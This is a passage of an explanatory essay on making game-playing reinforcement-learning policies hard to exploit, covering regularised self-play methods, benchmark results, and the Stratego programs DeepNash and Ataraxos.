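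An attack that worked in simulation might still fail on a real robot. It could depend on how the simulator calculates contact between two bodies, or on knowing the opponent's exact position. Training the attacker on hardware would avoid this problem but would be slow and hard on the machines. HoloBoxing's policy learned from 491,520 control steps of a fiftieth of a second each. A single pair of robots would need about 2.7 hours to collect that many steps, not counting the time to stand them up after falls or repair them.

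A cheaper test would train the exploiter in simulation, then have it and an ordinary opponent each fight the frozen boxer in physical bouts for comparison. The test would need sensors that can score punches, which the X-Box robots lacked, and many more than 18 bouts.

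## Can a single policy be made hard to exploit without a population?

Population methods store many policies because a single learner in self-play tends to cycle through strategies. The alternative is to keep one policy and change its learning rule so that the cycles shrink. In regularised self-play, the learner still shifts towards the actions that earn the most against its current opponent, but a penalty pulls it back towards a reference policy. With suitable settings, the latest policy itself approaches equilibrium, so there is no need to store earlier ones.

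### A pull towards a reference policy

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, give the rule for one such method, magnetic mirror descent. The next policy is the π that maximises

(average of q(a) when π chooses a) − α × KL(π ‖ ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ πₜ)

Here q(a) is the average payoff of action a against the current opponent, ρ is the reference policy, πₜ is the current policy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The weight α sets how strongly the policy is pulled toward ρ, and η sets how far it can move in one update.

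How small the updates must be depends on the strength of the pull. Suppose a policy for ordinary rock-paper-scissors plays against itself, starting slightly away from uniform play, which gives every move the same probability. With η = 0.5 and no pull, its distance from uniform play grows by about 4 per cent at each update, so it spirals outwards. Adding a pull of α = 0.2 towards a uniform reference makes the distance shrink by about 5 per cent at each update. With a pull of only 0.02, the policy spirals outwards again unless the updates are smaller. Reducing η to 0.05 makes it spiral inwards, though very slowly.

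The drawback of a strong pull is that it also changes the policy's resting point. The table shows that point for the version of the game in which scissors doubles the stakes, again with a uniform reference.

| Strength of the pull (α) | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 42.7% | 30.6% | 26.7% | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 41.3% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 0.02 |
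| Equilibrium of the game | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 |

One solution is to start with a strong pull toward the reference policy and large updates, then reduce both during training. Another is to make the reference a moving average of the policy's past versions, so that it slowly follows the policy. When the policy stops changing, the reference catches up and the pull disappears. If every move still has some probability, the policy can stop changing only where all moves have the same expected payoff, which is an equilibrium.

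Proofs for games with many moves are more limited. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proved that a policy-gradient method, which adjusts a policy directly towards higher reward, approaches a regularised equilibrium in self-play. "Best-iterate" means that some policy during training comes close to this equilibrium, but not necessarily the last one.

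### Seven thousand training runs

PPO, the algorithm used to train the MuJoCo attackers, already has the ingredients of regularised self-play. It raises expected reward, limits the size of each update, and usually includes a bonus for randomness that acts like a pull towards a uniform reference policy. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that PPO did badly in earlier comparisons because researchers used the small bonuses that suit single-agent problems.

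Rudolph and colleagues tested this on five games with hidden information: Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, and two versions each of noughts and crosses and 3 × 3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. A player can face between 6 and 27 million distinguishable situations in these games, far more than in Leduc poker. They wrote software that calculates exact exploitability for each game in under two minutes.

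One study tried 50 settings for each of seven algorithms, then retrained the best five settings with ten new random seeds. This came to 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. PPO and two similar policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and performed about equally well. Neural fictitious self-play matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did poorly in three of the games, but some of its runs found an equilibrium in one version of Hex. In head-to-head games, the policy-gradient methods matched or beat all the others.

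This is strong evidence against the belief that ordinary policy-gradient methods cannot handle hidden information, but weaker evidence against populations in general. Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original PSRO, not later versions that train several best responses at once or choose policies by how much protection they add. PSRO also had to divide its 10 million training steps among many best responses, and preliminary runs suggested that every algorithm would have kept improving with more training. The policy-gradient methods also had a small tuning advantage, because their search started from a randomness bonus already known to work in such games.

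### A reference that follows the policy

A uniform reference pulls the policy towards every action equally, including useless ones. Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, replaced it with a moving average of the policy network's own weights. After each round of updates,

reference weights ← (1 − τ) × reference weights + τ × policy weights

where τ is a small number. As the policy learns to avoid a bad action, the reference gradually stops pulling towards it. The average also retains some of the strategies that the policy has cycled through recently, so the policy is less likely to abandon them entirely.

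The researchers compared this with two uniform-reference versions of PPO that differ in how the pull weakens during training. They used three small games and two harder variants of each. In the "navigation" variant, a player must cross a grid to the square for its chosen move, and forfeits if it arrives late. The table gives average exploitability over 24 seeds for six of the nine games.

| Game | Uniform, linear schedule | Uniform, power-law schedule | EMAgnet, latest policy | EMAgnet, averaged policy |
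|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| Goofspiel, four cards | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Rock-paper-scissors with navigation | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
| Goofspiel with navigation | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| Kuhn poker with navigation | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

EMAgnet did best in every game except biased rock-paper-scissors, where the differences were not statistically significant. Its advantage was largest in absolute terms in Goofspiel with navigation. In that game, most sequences of steps end in a forfeit, so a uniform reference keeps pulling the policy towards losing. Once that pull is weak enough for the policy to navigate reliably, it may be too weak to keep the policy randomising.

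In several games, the network with averaged weights was less exploitable than the latest one. Storing it takes only one extra copy of the weights, but averaging weights does not average behaviour, so the convergence guarantees for average policies do not apply. None of the methods came close to perfect play in biased rock-paper-scissors, even though the game has only three moves and can be solved by hand.

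### Starting in the middle of a game

Regularisation cannot help a policy that never reaches the important decisions. Lanier and colleagues therefore start some training games from positions recorded in earlier play. The recorded players need to handle the basic controls well but don't need good strategy. In the experiments, they navigated perfectly but chose their moves at random. Wu similarly started some of KataGo's training games from hand-picked ring positions.

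Starting training from recorded positions made little difference in Kuhn poker and Goofspiel when the games involved no navigation. When each Goofspiel move required ten steps of navigation, ordinary self-play stalled at an exploitability of about 4 to 6. With 20 steps, its exploitability stayed at about 6 and it learned nothing useful. Training that used the recorded positions reached much lower exploitability in both cases.

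This method is risky in games with hidden information. For example, in a turn-based version of rock-paper-scissors, the first player makes a choice and keeps it face down. If every training game starts after that choice, and the recorded choices are evenly split among rock, paper and scissors, the second player scores zero on average whatever it does. It could therefore learn to play rock every time, and a real opponent would then beat it with paper.

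Lanier and colleagues built a game to test for this problem. When all training games started from recorded positions, exploitability stayed above 0.7, even with no navigation. To fix this, they started half the games from the real beginning and gave the network an extra input indicating which kind of game it was playing. With this input set to "real beginning" during the test, most of the problem disappeared.

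### DeepNash

Stratego is a much larger test. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10 × 10 board and tries to capture the other's flag, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em.

DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego by regularised self-play. According to Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego*, its training repeated three steps: add a penalty for straying from a reference policy, solve the modified game, and make the solution the new reference. DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash reached the all-time top three on Gravon, an online Stratego platform. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that former world champion Vincent de Boer expected it to do very well at a World Championship.

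DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9 against visitors at the 2023 World Championship, losing most of its games against the highest-ranked players it met. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* why the Gravon result had been misleading. Most strong players had already left the site, and those who remained did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. AlphaStar's anonymous games on the StarCraft ladder had the same limitation.

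### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, which beat the most successful Stratego player in history. Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* that *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026. Ataraxos learned from self-play alone, with one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them.

The pull on the move network is towards a policy that picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it. In training iteration t, its strength is

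0.05 / t^0.3

The strength of the pull falls from 0.05 to about 0.002 over about 42,000 iterations, while the learning rate falls by a factor of 20. Sokota and colleagues found that weakening the pull too slowly left the program underdeveloped. Weakening it too fast brought quick early gains, but play later became predictable, learning stalled, and the program was often easy to exploit. With the chosen schedule, later versions generally beat earlier ones, so there was little sign of cycling.

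Ataraxos also searches before each move during a game. A third network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out 1,000 short continuations. It uses the results to make one more regularised update, for that move only, which includes a pull towards the move network's policy. Removing that pull lowered the program's Elo rating from 2218 to 1733, below the 2095 it achieved without search. Without the pull, the search exploited peculiarities of the program's own network that other opponents did not share.

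Training cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash's training would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million. DeepMind told them DeepNash's code no longer worked, so they could not play the two programs against each other.

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, losing one and drawing four. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had time to prepare between games, and earned $100 for each win. *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, AtaraxosAI's archive of the games, reports that De Boer considered the fixed strategy a large handicap. At the 2025 World Championship, the program won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

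Niemeijer got even more practice against a separate version for Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces a side. Without search, it beat him by 26 wins to 21 with three draws. In a second series of 50 games, it used search and won by 31 to 14 with five draws. His experience was not enough to offset the stronger opponent, but we can't tell how much he had learned because the opponent changed between the two series.

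### Why beating a champion does not measure exploitability

A champion is only one opponent, and another might do better against the same policy. Niemeijer averaged −0.7 a game against Ataraxos, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1. This average is a lower bound on Ataraxos's exploitability, but an uninformative one, because exploitability is never negative. Ataraxos might be almost unexploitable, or it might lose every game to an opponent that nobody has trained.

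The match was still a better test than DeepNash's games on Gravon, because Niemeijer was looking for weaknesses. But he had only 20 games to find one, whereas the attackers of Go programs used a learning algorithm and vast numbers of games. Sokota and colleagues did not report training an exploiter against Ataraxos.

Such an attack could be fairly cheap, because the team has released its code. If it needed 14 per cent of the victim's training compute, as the cyclic attack on KataGo did, it would cost about $1,100. Attacking the program with search switched on would cost more, since each move takes about 300 times as long. An attacker could start with the move network alone, as the KataGo attackers did.

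This test is worth running because regularisation remedies cycling, but KataGo's weakness seems to have involved positions that seldom arose in self-play. Regularising towards random moves adds some variety, but it would rarely produce a trap that needs dozens of coordinated moves.

*Generals.io*, an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map, offers more evidence of strength. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a single policy for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. A moving average of the network's weights played better than the latest weights, as in several of the EMAgnet games. An opponent could learn a program's habits over 256 games, but playing against humans is still no substitute for testing against a trained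 exploiter.

### What a population can still offer

The best evidence for regularised self-play comes from games in which researchers can calculate exploitability. Rudolph and colleagues and Maidment and colleagues both used exploitability to choose their settings, such as the strength of the regularisation. Nobody can calculate it in Stratego or StarCraft. Sokota and colleagues tracked Ataraxos's progress by its results against a fixed reference opponent, which measures strength rather than exploitability. The exploiters in a league do search for weaknesses throughout training. But a developer could get much the same information without a league, by occasionally training exploiters against a single regularised policy.

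A second argument for populations is that they discover different strategies. Regularisation encourages randomness in individual actions, which rarely produces a new long-term plan. Exploiters can keep developing such a plan even while it loses to most opponents. But AlphaStar's league also relied heavily on human games for its variety, and Ataraxos, which used neither a population nor human games, found unfamiliar arrangements and bluffs that top players considered too risky.

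The two approaches can also be combined. The penalty that kept AlphaStar's agents close to human play was a form of regularisation, and PSRO could use a regularised learner to compute its best responses.

### Safe play and exploitative play

Populations have a clearer advantage when the aim is to win as much as possible from weak opponents. But this can make a policy easier to exploit: playing rock more often wins more against the nine rock-paper-scissors policies that favour scissors, but loses more to an opponent that plays paper.

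| Policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Gain against the nine | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Even randomisation | 0 | 0 |
| Champion (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Two-thirds rock, one-third scissors | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Pure rock | 0.40 | 1 |

Playing rock two-thirds of the time and scissors the rest earns two-thirds as much as pure rock, the best response, with a third of the exploitability. It also does better than the champion on both measures. A player who is unsure about the opponent would therefore do well to stop short of the full best response.

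Choosing a point on this scale requires some idea of who the opponents will be. Rudolph and colleagues point out that learning this may take too many resources, or that there may be no stable mix of opponents to learn about. This is the usual reason for minimising exploitability instead. They add that in complex games, even a policy with low but positive exploitability tends to beat real opponents reliably.

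Rock-paper-scissors exaggerates how much a player gives up by playing safely, because every move does equally well against an opponent who chooses among the three with equal probability. In Stratego, players can make many outright errors, and a sound policy profits from them without adapting. Ataraxos beat Niemeijer with a fixed strategy, though a program that learned his habits might have won by more.

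To learn such habits, an agent needs practice against flawed opponents, as AlphaExploitem had in poker. Self-play between strong copies provides little of it.
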